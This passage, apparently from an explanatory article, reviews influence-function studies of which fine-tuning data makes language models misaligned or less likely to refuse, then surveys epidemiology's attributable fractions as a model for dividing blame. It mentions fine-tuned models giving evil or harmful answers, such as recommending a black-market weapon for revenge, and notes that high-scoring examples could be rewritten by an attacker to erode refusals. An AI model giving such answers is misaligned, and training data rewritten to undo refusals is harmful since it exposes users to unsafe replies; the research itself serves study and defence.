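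When Ilyas and Engstrom removed random 1% subsets from the training data of a small image classifier, MAGIC's predicted losses had a Spearman correlation of 0.96 with the actual losses, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned to follow instructions, the correlation was 0.97, and existing methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC's predictions were also about the right size, while those of EK-FAC and of TRAK, which compresses gradients to save work, were not of the right order of magnitude. *Bergson* (2026) reports a separate check in which 400 retrainings of the small language model GPT-2 gave LDS values comparable to the published ones for MAGIC and EK-FAC.

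These figures are strong evidence that training data can have predictable effects, but they come from removing random samples, which contain a broad mix of examples. A question about responsibility usually concerns a chosen set, such as all the answers that one contractor wrote, and the examples in such a set tend to be similar. Predictions that are accurate for random removals may not be accurate for a chosen set. The predictions also got worse as the removals grew from 1% to 20% of the data.

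The method has two practical limits. First, training must be smooth, meaning that doubling a small change in an example's weight roughly doubles its effect, and many standard training procedures are not smooth. Ilyas and Engstrom often address this by training for a few hundred steps first and treating the result as the starting point, but then the data from those steps receive no scores. Second, the calculation takes three to five times as much computation as training the model and must be repeated for each behaviour. This is practical for a fine-tuning run of 369 steps, like the one on career advice, but not for pretraining.

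### Removing the top-scoring examples

In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) ran remove-and-retrain tests on emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on four datasets, which contained extreme opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code, or wrong solutions to school mathematics problems. Half of each dataset was harmless answers. A language model then rated how "evil" or sycophantic the fine-tuned models were on a scale from 0 to 100.

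Removing the top-scoring examples substantially reduced the trait, and training on those examples alone increased it. Training Qwen on the full set of insecure code produced an evil score of only about 1, while training on the top-scoring subset produced a score about ten times as high. A small part of the data can therefore have a much stronger effect than the whole, because the rest dilutes or counteracts it.

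Kowal and colleagues also changed what the scores measure. Ordinary influence functions measure how a training example affects the probability of particular bad replies, whereas Concept Influence measures how it affects a concept vector, a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait such as evil. Concept Influence separated harmful from harmless examples better than ordinary influence functions did.

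Half of the data was deliberately bad, however, so a method could pass this test by recognising bad answers, without predicting anything about retraining. Kowal and colleagues tried such a method, a vector filter that measures how strongly each training text activates the evil direction in the model before fine-tuning. It ran about 20 times faster than influence functions and was competitive when the training topic was close to the test questions. On the mathematics mistakes, which don't look evil, it sometimes failed completely, whereas the influence methods still found the examples that mattered. The mathematics dataset is therefore the best evidence here that the influence scores contain causal information.

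The vector filter did best on real data. In an experiment by Kowal and colleagues, fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, raised the model's evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% of conversations that the filter rated safest gave a score of 0.8 and didn't reduce the model's ability to follow instructions. A developer who only wants a safer model may therefore not need causal scores.

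Influence scores have done poorly in other remove-and-retrain tests. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Lee, Rosser and colleagues (2026) ranked 25,000 fine-tuning documents by their influence on broad behaviours, then retrained without the top 10% or 25%. This often worked no better than removing documents at random, and sometimes worse.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, found the same problem with smaller interventions. They scored the fine-tuning data of four models for influence on abstention, which means declining to answer questions that have no reliable answer. They then took the 2.5% of examples with the most positive scores and the 2.5% with the most negative, and either deleted them or doubled their weight, keeping the data in the same order across runs. The effects were inconsistent, often no larger than those of changing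 random examples, and sometimes in the wrong direction.

They then kept the questions in the selected examples but rewrote each reply as either an abstention or an answer. This reliably shifted the models' behaviour in both directions, and by more than rewriting random examples did. A further experiment tested whether OLMo2-7B refused harmful requests. The table gives the model's score on HarmBench, a set of such requests. Higher scores are safer, and the model scored 0.841 without any intervention.

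| Intervention | Examples predicted to support refusal | Examples predicted to oppose refusal | Random examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Double the weight | 0.816 | 0.863 | 0.853 |
| Rewrite the reply as a refusal | 0.859 | 0.838 | 0.844 |
| Rewrite the reply to comply | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.631 |

Deleting the examples that supposedly supported refusal had the same effect as deleting those that supposedly opposed it. Doubling either group's weights moved the score the wrong way. Yet rewriting the supposedly supportive examples to comply with the request did far more damage than rewriting random ones, although the damage was about the same on two of the other safety tests.

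The difference between deleting and rewriting a training example matters for assigning responsibility. Deleting an example shows what it contributed as written, while rewriting it shows what it could have taught the model with different content. According to Luo and colleagues' results, a high score can identify an example that an attacker could rewrite to do a lot of harm, even if its current text has done none.

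The tests differ in ways that may explain why Kowal and colleagues succeeded where the others failed. Their datasets had a clear line between harmful and harmless examples, and the harmful half was the only new source of the trait. Abstention and refusal are spread over many ordinary fine-tuning examples, so those that remain after a deletion may teach much the same lesson. (Paulo and colleagues tested this kind of redundancy directly on the career dataset.)

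### Finding the text that taught the model

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested influence functions on pretraining, where nobody normally knows which text a model learned something from. They pretrained one model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus with every sentence containing a particular grammatical pattern removed. For words like "anymore", which normally need a negation, the largest model trained on the full corpus was correct on 86% of test pairs, while its counterpart trained without the relevant sentences was correct on 54%, close to chance. They then kept only the test items that the first model got right and the second got wrong, and checked whether influence functions traced these items to the removed sentences.

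The success rate depended heavily on the pattern. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten top-ranked training sentences contained the pattern. The share was at most 51% for "anymore" and similar words and for the word order of certain questions, at most 35% for facts about the world, and 30% for reflexives such as "himself". Sindlinger and colleagues trained only one model in each condition, on up to 5.6 billion tokens of text, which is small by current standards.

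A low figure doesn't always mean the scores were wrong. Many of the other top-ranked sentences were indirectly related to the pattern. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" may help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". Sindlinger and colleagues say the experiments in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) support this reading, because removing influential sentences without the pattern reduced accuracy more than removing random ones. The results for facts are harder to defend. Only 19% of the top-ranked sentences mentioned both parts of a fact, such as Paris and France, and many were fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues warn that such errors could lead to unfair compensation or unwarranted blame.

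They compared influence functions with BM25, a standard search formula that ranks texts by the words they share with a query. BM25 found the reflexives perfectly and matched the best influence method on questions, but did worse on everything else. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, investigated what these differences depend on. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, such as a made-up function that always returns the same value, so that the documents stating a fact were its only possible source. They then varied the number of documents per fact.

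With one document per fact, TRAK ranked the right document first about 90% of the time and EK-FAC 70%. With 50 documents per fact, TRAK found fewer than 10% of them and EK-FAC 45%. Adding irrelevant documents phrased like the test question reduced TRAK's recall almost to zero. BM25 did well throughout, because the invented names appeared in both the question and the right documents.

Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DATE-LM*, removed this advantage by replacing names in the supporting documents, for instance Microsoft with Google. For a model with one billion weights, BM25 then found 24% of the relevant documents and EK-FAC found 49%. So when text similarity does as well as influence scores, the test may show only that the source and the output share distinctive words. It can't show that influence scores merely measure similarity, or that similarity measures cause.

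Influence scores can also confuse harmful examples with safe ones that resemble them. Jiao and colleagues hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations and scored each method on a scale where 1 means it ranked all the unsafe examples first. EK-FAC scored 0.609. When they added examples of safe replies to toxic requests, its score fell to 0.334, while that of WildGuard, a classifier that uses the text but not the trained model, fell only from 0.827 to 0.817. An investigator relying on these influence scores would have wrongly identified many examples that taught the model to refuse as sources of harmful behaviour.

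In an earlier, even more pessimistic study, *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) reported that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests. They blamed approximation error, uncertain convergence and the weak link between changes in weights and changes in behaviour. They did not test EK-FAC or MAGIC, and later results show that how well influence functions work depends on the method and the task.

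### Why the predictions degrade

As in the example of the mean, influence functions use a straight line to approximate an effect that is usually curved, so their predictions get worse as more data are removed. This is why MAGIC's accuracy declines when 20% of the data are removed, even though its derivatives are exact.

Yu and colleagues found a related problem in the usual training loss. If the model gives probability p to a token, the gradient of the loss −log p is

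∇(−log p) = (1 − p) ∇(−log[p/(1 − p)]).

The gradient of a token's loss equals 1 − p times the gradient of its negative log-odds, another measure of how badly the model predicts the token. Here p is the probability the model gives the token. At p = 0.99 the factor 1 − p is 0.01, so the token that states a fact contributes almost nothing to the score once the model has learned the fact well. Yu and colleagues dropped this factor and counted only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one test with 50 documents per fact, plus distracting documents, these changes raised the recall of a simple gradient method from 0.01 to 1.00.

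Dropping the factor also improved predictions about the effect of removing documents. On a separate benchmark of real facts, Yu and colleagues removed the top-ranked documents and retrained. When they removed the most documents, accuracy fell by 40% instead of 8% for TRAK, and by 46% instead of 30% for EK-FAC with both changes. This is probably because the factor describes the finished model, which is confident about the fact. If every document stating the fact is removed, the retrained model isn't confident, and the tokens that looked unimportant turn out to be essential.

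Unfinished training is another source of error. Trajectory-based methods, which follow the run step by step as TracIn does, avoid that problem but make errors of their own. If training uses one example per step, removing example z from step s changes the final loss on a test example by approximately

η_s ∇ℓ(test, θ_T)ᵀ [∏ (I − η_t H_t)] ∇ℓ(z, θ_s),

where the product runs over all the steps t after s. The right-hand gradient is the push that z gave to the weights, the product carries this push through the later steps, and the left-hand gradient converts it into a change in loss. Each factor in the product treats one later step as linear, and the errors accumulate.

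In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured these errors by removing examples from single steps and retraining. They found the scores were least reliable for examples used early in a long run, and for runs with high learning rates. When they fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.276 at the highest learning rate they tried and 0.665 at the lowest.

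Existing formulas also introduce error by assuming simple gradient descent. Developers usually train with AdamW, which divides each weight's average gradient by a running estimate of the gradient's size. Correcting the formula for AdamW raised the best correlation for GPT-2 from 0.480 to 0.842.

Even an influence score that predicts retraining perfectly can measure the wrong behaviour. Influence functions need a quantity with a gradient. A judge's verdict that an answer is harmful has none, so researchers use the loss on sample replies instead. Luo and colleagues, for example, used the average log-probability of 300 abstaining replies, but evaluated whether the model abstained.

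Kowal and colleagues show how such a substitute can mislead. One of their fine-tuned models answered a question about revenge by recommending a black-market weapon, and also mentioned identity checks and privacy law. Ordinary influence functions traced the answer to training data about legal terms, tax relief and food, because the loss covers every word of the reply. Concept Influence traced it to data about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

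### What an accurate score would settle

Even with accurate scores, the sum of zero would remain an obstacle to dividing blame. If every example's weight is multiplied by the same number, the average gradient and the estimate of its size are multiplied by that number too. AdamW divides one by the other, so its update stays the same, apart from the effect of a small constant that prevents division by zero. Where that constant is negligible, the model hardly changes, so the exact derivatives that MAGIC computes must also sum to nearly zero.

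Influence scores would be useful for questions about removal. Suppose that one contractor wrote 600 of the 5,900 career answers, and the company wants to know whether they made the model misaligned. It doesn't need scores for this, because it can fine-tune the model again without those answers. But if it suspects any of a thousand contractors, or if the text came from pretraining, testing every possibility would take too much retraining. The company could then use scores to choose the few sets most worth removing, and retrain without them to check the predictions. If the scores were as accurate for chosen sets as MAGIC's are for random ones, it could often skip the retraining. It could state with some confidence that the same training without those 600 answers would have produced a model that gave misaligned answers, say, 40% of the time instead of 45%.

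## Attributable fractions: excess cases and etiologic cases

If retraining without one contractor's 600 answers lowers the rate of misaligned answers from 45% to 40%, then 5 in every 45 misaligned answers, or 11%, depend on that contractor's work. Epidemiologists call this an attributable fraction, and since the early 1950s they have used such fractions to say how much of a disease is due to smoking, radiation or polluted air. But the contractor's work may have played a part in much more than 11% of the misaligned answers.

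### Levin's formula

The measure comes from early research on lung cancer. Columbia Public Health's *Adjusted Attributable Fractions* credits Levin with introducing it in 1953. It starts from the risk ratio, RR, which is the risk of disease among exposed people divided by the risk among unexposed people. Among the exposed, the attributable fraction is

(RR − 1)/RR.

Suppose that 30 of 1,000 smokers develop a disease within ten years, compared with 10 of every 1,000 non-smokers. The risk ratio is 3 and the fraction is 2/3, because 20 of the smokers' 30 cases are in excess of the 10 we would expect if they had not smoked. Levin's formula gives the fraction for a whole population in which a share p is exposed:

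p(RR − 1)/[1 + p(RR − 1)].

If a quarter of the population smokes, the population attributable fraction is 1/3. A population of 1,000 smokers and 3,000 non-smokers would have 60 cases, 20 of them excess.

In the career experiment, fewer than 5% of the original model's answers were misaligned, compared with 45% after fine-tuning, so the risk ratio is at least 9 and the attributable fraction is at least 89%. The fine-tuned model gave about 198 misaligned answers, at least 176 more than the original model would have given.

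The formula is correct only if the exposed people would have had the same risk as the unexposed people had they not been exposed. Suzuki and Yamamoto (2023), in *Attributable fraction and related measures*, illustrate this with 1,000 imaginary people, half of them overweight and half of normal weight. During the study, 72 of the overweight people and 90 of the others die, so being overweight seems to protect people, and Levin's formula gives −11%. But 40% of the people of normal weight smoke, compared with 10% of the overweight people. Among both smokers and non-smokers, overweight people are 1.2 times as likely to die as people of normal weight. If everybody had been of normal weight, 150 people would have died instead of 162, so the correct fraction is 7.4%. Researchers often try to correct for this by using the adjusted risk ratio of 1.2 in Levin's formula, but this gives 9.1%, which is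 also wrong.

Developers can largely avoid this problem by asking the original and fine-tuned models the same questions. But even a perfect comparison doesn't settle what "due to" means.

### Excess cases and etiologic cases

Greenland and Robins (1988), in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, imagine a group of former soldiers who were exposed to radiation from a nuclear weapons test. Researchers follow them for a fixed period, say 20 years, and want to know what fraction of their leukaemia cases is attributable to the radiation. Greenland and Robins sort the cases by what would have happened without it:

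- **Type 0:** the radiation had no effect on when the disease began.
- **Type 1:** the radiation made the disease begin earlier, but the person would still have developed it before the end of the period.
- **Type 2:** without the radiation, the person would have developed the disease after the end of the period or not at all.

Write A0, A1 and A2 for the numbers of each type, and M for the total number of cases under study. Type 2 cases are the excess cases, since they would not have occurred by the end of the period without the exposure. Etiologic cases are those in whose causation the exposure played a part, so they include both type 1 and type 2. This gives two different attributable fractions:

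excess fraction = A2/M

etiologic fraction = (A1 + A2)/M.

Greenland and Robins found that textbooks used the same term for both. Some defined the attributable fraction as the proportion of disease that would not have occurred without the exposure, which leaves out type 1. Others defined it as the proportion of cases due to the exposure, which seems to include type 1. Rothman's *Modern Epidemiology* contained both kinds of wording within two pages.

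The difference can be large. Suppose that 24 of the soldiers develop leukaemia within 20 years, none of them in the first five years and six in the last five, and that 18 would have developed it within that time without the radiation. The radiation may have made every case begin five years early. Without it, the six cases from the last five years would have occurred after the 20-year period, so they are excess cases. The other 18 would still have occurred within the period, but later. The excess fraction is therefore 6/24, or 25%, while the etiologic fraction is 100%, because every patient lost five years of healthy life.

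The radiation may instead have caused bone marrow mutations that gave six soldiers leukaemia, and done nothing to the rest. The other 18 cases would have occurred at the same time anyway. Both fractions would then be 25%. So 24 cases where 18 were expected could mean that the radiation harmed all of the patients or only a quarter of them.

Greenland and Robins use rabies to show how much the two fractions can differ. Before modern life support, rabies killed everyone whose nervous system it reached, so its etiologic fraction for death among these patients was 100%. But if we follow patients born in 1860 for 120 years after infection, the excess fraction is zero, because all of them would have died by then even without rabies.

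In another of their examples, a machine gun kills a soldier at the Somme in 1916, ten seconds before a shell explodes in his trench. The bullet caused his death, so he is an etiologic case for machine-gun fire whatever the shell would have done. If the shell would have killed him, he is not an excess case for that day, because he would have been dead by the end of it without the bullet. If he would have survived the explosion and lived another 70 years, he is also an excess case for any period shorter than that.

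### Why more data cannot separate the types

The researchers learn from a perfect comparison group that 18 soldiers would have developed leukaemia without the radiation. These are the type 0 and type 1 cases together, so A0 + A1 = 18 and A2 = 6. The totals don't show how to divide the 18 between the two types, because patients of both types would have leukaemia by the end of the study with or without radiation. A study ten times as large would find about 240 cases instead of the expected 180, and the same two explanations would fit.

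The dates of the cases give only a minimum for the number of cases the exposure brought forward. If by some date the exposed group has had ten more cases than the comparison group, the exposure must have brought forward at least ten. The true number could still be much higher, and to find it, researchers need to know how the exposure causes the disease.

*Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* (Gatto and Campbell, 2010) explains the difficulty in terms of sufficient causes. A sufficient cause is a set of conditions that together bring about a disease, and each condition in the set is a component cause. Suppose an exposure causes a disease in combination with condition U, while conditions V and W together cause it without the exposure. Each of U, V and W affects 40% of exposed people during the study, independently of the others. Then 40% of exposed people complete the first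 set, 16% complete the second, and 6.4% complete both.

Of the exposed people, 49.6% fall ill, and 16% would have done so without the exposure, so the excess fraction is 33.6/49.6, or 68%. The etiologic fraction depends on the 6.4% who complete both sets, since the disease comes from whichever set is complete first. It is 81% if the set with the exposure is always first, and 68% if the other set always is. The same number of people fall ill in both cases.

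The two fractions are equal when no type 1 cases exist and the exposure never prevents the disease. In many outbreaks of food poisoning, for example, nobody would have fallen ill without the contaminated food, so both fractions are 100%. Researchers can conclude this only because they know the mechanism.

If an exposure prevents some cases and causes others, even the number of excess cases becomes uncertain. An exposure that caused ten cases and prevented four would produce the same difference of six as one that caused six and prevented none. Suzuki and Yamamoto therefore treat a positive attributable fraction as only a lower bound on the etiologic fraction. Training data probably has the same problem, since one example may make some answers worse and others better.

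The definition in terms of sufficient causes still applies to a language model, although a single answer cannot arrive "earlier" as a disease can. Bad advice contributed to a misaligned answer if it belonged to the set of conditions that actually produced the answer. For the whole career dataset, the etiologic fraction lies between 89% and 100%, so the ambiguity matters little. For the contractor's 600 answers, it could be between 11% and 100%. Retraining without those answers shows how many fewer misaligned answers the model would give, but not whether the contractor's work also helped to produce the rest.

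### A third fraction, based on rates

Many studies report the rate at which cases occur instead of the proportion of people who have become cases by a certain date. The rate, or incidence density, is the number of new cases divided by the total time for which people were at risk. With ID₁ for the rate under exposure and ID₀ for the rate without it, the incidence-density fraction is

(ID₁ − ID₀)/ID₁.

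The incidence-density fraction is also (RR − 1)/RR, but here RR is a ratio of rates rather than risks. Greenland and Robins show that it can differ from both the excess fraction and the etiologic fraction. In their example, an exposure halves the remaining lifetime of every exposed person. Without the exposure, people die at a constant rate and live T more years on average, so the rate is 1/T. With it, the rate is 2/T, so the incidence-density fraction is 50%, but the etiologic fraction is 100% because the exposure makes everyone die earlier.

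The excess fraction depends on how long the researchers wait. By time T, a proportion 1 − e⁻² of the exposed people have died, and 1 − e⁻¹ would have died without the exposure, so the excess fraction is

[(1 − e⁻²) − (1 − e⁻¹)]/(1 − e⁻²) = 0.27.

If T is 20 years, the figures for 1,000 exposed people are as follows.

| Years of follow-up | Deaths with the exposure | Deaths without it | Excess fraction |
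|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 181 | 95 | 48% |
| 20 | 865 | 632 | 27% |
| 40 | 982 | 865 | 12% |
| 60 | 998 | 950 | 5% |

The incidence-density fraction is close to the excess fraction while few people have died, and it equals the etiologic fraction under some models of how a disease arises. But in general it can be higher or lower than either. It can be negative even for an exposure that causes disease and never prevents it. If the exposure kills frail people early, the survivors may later have a lower death rate than the unexposed group, which still includes its frail members. Some risk assessors had called this measure the "assigned share", but Greenland and Robins proposed the name "incidence-density fraction" because it can be negative.

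The length of follow-up matters for language models too. Suppose each answer has a 5% chance of being misaligned before fine-tuning and a 45% chance after it, independently of the other answers. The incidence-density fraction is then 89% at every question. Among users who have received at least one misaligned answer, the excess fraction is also 89% after one question, but it falls to 36% after 20 questions, because 64% of users would have received a misaligned answer from the original model anyway. After 100 questions it is below 1%, so a company could truthfully report that fine-tuning accounts for 89% of misaligned answers, or for less than 1% of the users who received one.

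### Choosing a measure

Greenland and Robins recommend the excess fraction when all that matters is whether something happens by a certain time. For example, doctors studying whether the drug oxytocin causes deaths during childbirth need to know how many more babies die before the end of delivery with the drug. If the drug only changes the moment of an unavoidable death during labour, the number of deaths stays the same. The excess fraction also suits planners who need to know how many extra cases to expect.

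The etiologic fraction suits compensation, where it matters how many people an exposure has harmed. In the 1980s, Senator Orrin Hatch proposed paying each exposed patient the attributable fraction of the full value of the loss. If the loss were valued at $100,000 for each of the 24 leukaemia patients, they would receive $600,000 in total under the excess fraction. Under the etiologic fraction, they would receive either the same amount or $2.4 million, depending on a mechanism that cannot be determined from the data. Using the excess fraction because it is easier to estimate would favour whoever has to pay.

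Even if researchers knew the etiologic fraction, it would not measure how much each person lost. Greenland and Robins compare two inherited diseases, Tay-Sachs, which kills in early childhood, and Huntington's, whose carriers usually live well into adulthood. The etiologic fraction for death is close to 100% for both, but the excess fraction at age 20 is near 100% for Tay-Sachs and near zero for Huntington's.

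When timing matters, Greenland and Robins suggest measuring it directly, for instance as the average years of life lost. In the example of halved lifetimes with T at 20 years, people lose ten years on average. Researchers can estimate this loss by comparing how long the exposed group and a good comparison group survive, without knowing which deaths the exposure brought forward. For the chatbot users, the corresponding measure is the average number of questions up to and including the first misaligned answer, which falls from 20 to about 2.2.

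Years of life lost also have limits. Morfeld (2004), in *Years of Life Lost due to exposure*, shows that researchers can estimate the total without bias if the groups are comparable and the exposure never prevents deaths. But dividing this total by age at death or cause of death requires assumptions that no data can test. An average also doesn't show who was affected. In Greenland and Robins's example, a large etiologic fraction for death from homelessness would be a social concern even if housing would have extended some of those lives only slightly. They conclude that no single measure is always best.

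### The dispute over deaths from air pollution

Researchers and governments still disagree about these measures when counting deaths from air pollution. A 2015 article on a World Health Organization project quoted an estimate that air pollution in Europe would cause 340,000 premature deaths in 2020. Estimates of this kind multiply the number of deaths by (RR − 1)/RR. Morfeld and Erren objected that this formula does not give the number of premature deaths, meaning deaths that pollution brought forward.

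Héroux, Brunekreef and colleagues (2016) defended their calculation in *Response to "Quantifying the health impacts of ambient air pollutants"*. They argued that everybody dies eventually, so pollution causes no excess deaths when deaths from all causes are counted over whole lifetimes. Any death due to pollution must therefore be one that pollution brought forward, and they concluded that the formula correctly estimates the number of such deaths. They added that their risk ratios came from death rates per year of life, so the ratios reflect how much sooner exposed people die.

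Morfeld and Erren agreed that there are no excess deaths over a whole lifetime, but denied that the formula therefore counts the premature ones. They cited a theorem that Robins and Greenland proved in 1989. If exposure multiplies the death rate by the same factor RR at every age, the proportion of deaths that it brings forward can be anything from

(RR − 1)/RR^(RR/(RR − 1))

up to 100%. The lower limit is the largest gap that ever opens between the proportions of people still alive with and without the exposure. At that moment, at least this proportion of people are dead who would otherwise still be alive, so the exposure must have brought forward at least that many deaths.

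In the pollution study, the RR was 1.064 for each additional 10 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre of air. The usual formula gives 6.0% as the proportion of deaths attributable to such an increase, but the true proportion could be from 2.3% to 100%. According to Morfeld and Erren, the published number of deaths could therefore be as much as 94% too low or 164% too high, even if the risk ratio were known exactly.

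In their second reply, Héroux, Anderson and colleagues (2017) accepted that the formula can underestimate or overestimate the number of deaths. They still considered the result a reasonable, though ambiguous, estimate, and said they had never meant it to refer to identifiable deaths. They also pointed out that a British government committee had explained in 2010 that pollution probably shortens many more lives than the formula counts. Both sides preferred years of life lost as a measure.

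Morfeld and Erren were right about the mathematics. The formula measures how much pollution raises the death rate, which may be enough to compare two policies, but the data don't justify calling the result a number of premature deaths. *Analysis of air pollution mortality in terms of life expectancy changes* (2006) had already made a similar point from within pollution research. Pollution brings forward every death if it shortens everybody's life even slightly, but far fewer if it affects only a sensitive minority, and nobody knows which is the case.

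The argument continued in Germany over deaths attributed to nitrogen dioxide. In *Why is the Number of Premature Deaths Due to Environmental Exposures Not Appropriately Quantifiable?*, Morfeld and Erren (2019) criticised a study done for the federal environment agency. Plaß, Tobollik and colleagues (2019) replied, describing such criticism in their title as unjustified on closer inspection. Hammitt, Morfeld and colleagues (2020), including Erren, concluded in *Premature Deaths, Statistical Lives, and Years of Life Lost* that even randomised trials cannot show how many deaths an exposure has brought forward.

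The practice has continued. *Premature mortality and years of life lost attributable to ambient air pollution* (2026), a study of Israel, multiplies the number of premature deaths in each age group by the group's remaining life expectancy, and so treats the numbers of deaths as known. The European Environment Agency (2025) attributes 182,000 deaths and 1,914,000 years of life lost in the European Union in 2023 to fine particles. These figures suggest an average loss of about ten and a half years per victim. But if pollution had brought forward twice as many deaths, the same total loss would mean only about five years each.

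### Attributable compared with what?

The agency attributes the 182,000 deaths to particle levels above 5 micrograms per cubic metre, the World Health Organization's guideline. For the same population and exposure, the figure is 346,000 if the baseline is air containing no such particles, and 55,000 if it is 10 micrograms, the legal limit from 2030.

Levine (2006), in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, argues that "attributable" has no clear meaning until somebody names an intervention. Levin's formula describes what would happen if exposed people's risk suddenly fell to that of unexposed people and nothing else changed. She points out that no known intervention does this for obesity. Persuading people to eat better and exercise more, widespread liposuction, and a catastrophe that made everybody thin would each affect health differently, and the attributable fraction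 for obesity may not describe the result of any of them.

Levine also rejects using attributable fractions to summarise how much of a disease scientists have explained, a use that would not depend on anyone being able to intervene. Researchers have reported that the main known risk factors account for about 25% of breast cancer, and some have concluded that the other 75% is unexplained. But the figure depends on how broadly researchers define the exposure. If they counted being over 15 as a risk factor, they could attribute 100% of breast cancer to it without learning anything about the causes. Fractions for separate exposures can also add up to more than 100%. Levine would keep attributable fractions, but she expects anyone who publishes one to explain what it is useful for.

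Her objection applies equally to training data. If the exposure is "pretraining", the attributable fraction is 100%, because a model without it couldn't write a coherent answer. The developer can't use that figure to decide which documents to remove.

Attributable fractions also depend on the surrounding conditions. Greenland and Robins give the example of the gene for phenylketonuria, which causes severe intellectual disability only in people whose diet contains enough of the amino acid phenylalanine. In a population that eats very little phenylalanine, the fraction attributable to the gene approaches zero. Similarly, the 89% for the career dataset is specific to one model and 44 questions. Since the model misbehaves most on questions about safety and harm, a different mix of questions would give a different fraction.

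The contractor's 11% applies only to deleting the 600 answers and fine-tuning on the rest. If the company had replaced those 600 with good answers, the rate of misaligned answers might have fallen further, and if it had replaced them with another contractor's bad advice, the rate might not have fallen at all.

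## Joint causes: why shares overlap and how they can be divided

The attributable fractions of separate causes need not add up to 100%, so everyone else's contributions need not make up the 89% left after the contractor's 11%. If a case needed two causes, removing either one would have prevented it, so it counts in full towards both. Several rules divide such cases so that the total is 100%, but each relies on a convention that data cannot determine.

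### Component causes

Epidemiology's standard model of joint causes goes back to a 1976 paper by Rothman, who drew each way of getting a disease as a pie with several slices. Each pie is a sufficient cause, and its slices are the component causes. *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) specifies that the set must be minimal, meaning that every component is necessary for that set to work. In one of its examples, a head injury permanently disturbs somebody's balance. Many years later, on a windy day, the person falls on an icy path and breaks a hip. The old injury, the ice, the wind and the lack of a handrail may all belong to one sufficient cause, even though the injury happened years before the fall. Without any one of them, the hip would not have broken that day.

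A component cause can have a strong effect in one population and a weak effect in another, because its effect depends on how many people have the other components. Rothman and Greenland illustrate this with certain strains of fowl, whose shanks (lower legs) turn yellow if they eat yellow corn. A farmer who gives yellow corn to several strains sees yellow shanks in only one and concludes that the trait is genetic. Another farmer owns only the susceptible strain, gives some birds yellow corn and others white, and concludes that the trait comes from diet. Each is right about what makes the difference on that farm, but the trait requires both the genes and the corn. Rothman and Greenland see no reasonable way to assign a share of the causation to either.

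Phenylketonuria has the same structure, because it causes disability only when a person has both the gene and phenylalanine in their diet. Removing either would have prevented every case of disability, so each has an attributable fraction of 100%.

The gene's fraction of all intellectual disability depends on what people eat, even if the gene stays equally common and works in the same way. Suppose that 1,000 people in a region have an intellectual disability from other causes, and that ten more were born with phenylketonuria. If all ten eat an ordinary diet, the gene accounts for 10 of 1,010 cases, or about 1%. If doctors identify eight of the ten at birth and put them on a safe diet, it accounts for 2 of 1,002. If doctors identify and treat all ten, it accounts for none.

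Bad career advice probably has complements of this kind too. If the leading account of emergent misalignment is right, the advice strengthens villainous characters that the model learned in pretraining. The same 5,900 answers would then do less harm to a model that had never learned them.

### Smoking, asbestos and a total of 164%

Luo and colleagues illustrate the problem of apportionment with lung cancer figures from a 1986 study of a Norwegian county. The risk was 0.12% for people exposed to neither smoking nor asbestos, 0.95% for those who only smoked, 0.67% for those exposed only to asbestos, and 4.51% for those exposed to both. The table gives the expected number of cases among 10,000 people in each group.

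| | No asbestos | Asbestos |
|---|---|---|
| Non-smokers | 12 | 67 |
| Smokers | 95 | 451 |

We assume that smoking and asbestos cause all the differences between the groups. If the 10,000 people with both exposures had not smoked, 67 of them would have developed lung cancer instead of 451. Smoking therefore accounts for 384 excess cases, or 85%. There would have been 95 cases without the asbestos, so asbestos accounts for 356, or 79%. These shares add up to 164%, although removing both exposures would have prevented only 439 cases, or 97%.

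Twelve cases would occur without either exposure. Smoking alone adds 83 and asbestos alone adds 55, which brings the total to 150. The overlap is the other 301 cases, which occur only when people have both exposures. These cases are included in both smoking's 384 and asbestos's 356, so the two numbers add up to 301 more than the 439 cases that the exposures caused in total.

Benichou (2007), in *Biostatistics and epidemiology*, reports that the separate fractions for two exposures add up to the joint one only if nobody in the population has both exposures, or if the extra risk from having both equals the sum of the extra risks from having each alone. Rothman and Greenland say that the sum of the fractions has no upper limit. For example, if a cancer always needed five exposures, each would have a fraction of 100%, and the five would add up to 500%.

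Experts have made mistakes by forgetting this. In the 1970s, scientists at the US National Institutes of Health proposed that up to 40% of cancer was attributable to occupational exposures. Critics added up the percentages for smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes, and objected that much less than 40% was left over. Rothman and Greenland call this rebuttal fallacious because it assumes that every cancer has one cause. (The 40% may still have been too high for other reasons.)

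Krieger (2017), in *Health Equity and the Fallacy of Treating Causes of Population Health*, describes a more famous case. In 1981, Doll and Peto published a table of the causes of cancer deaths in the United States, headed by diet at 35% and tobacco at 30%. Their best estimates added up to 97%. They knew that such figures should not add up neatly to 100%, but they ignored the problem and hoped that nobody would add them up, which many readers did. When Peto published nearly the same table in 1985, he gave the total as "200 or more" and explained in a footnote that the listed figures came to about 100 only by coincidence.

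Krieger finds the same error in current public health work. The County Health Rankings, which compare American counties, assign 40% of health to social and economic factors, 30% to behaviour, 20% to clinical care and 10% to the physical environment. She blames the long habit of treating nature and nurture as competing causes. The fractions for several causes can add up to less than 100%, although Krieger claims they must exceed it. If everybody has two exposures and either alone would cause the disease, removing one prevents no cases, so both fractions are zero.

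### When an effect has parts to divide

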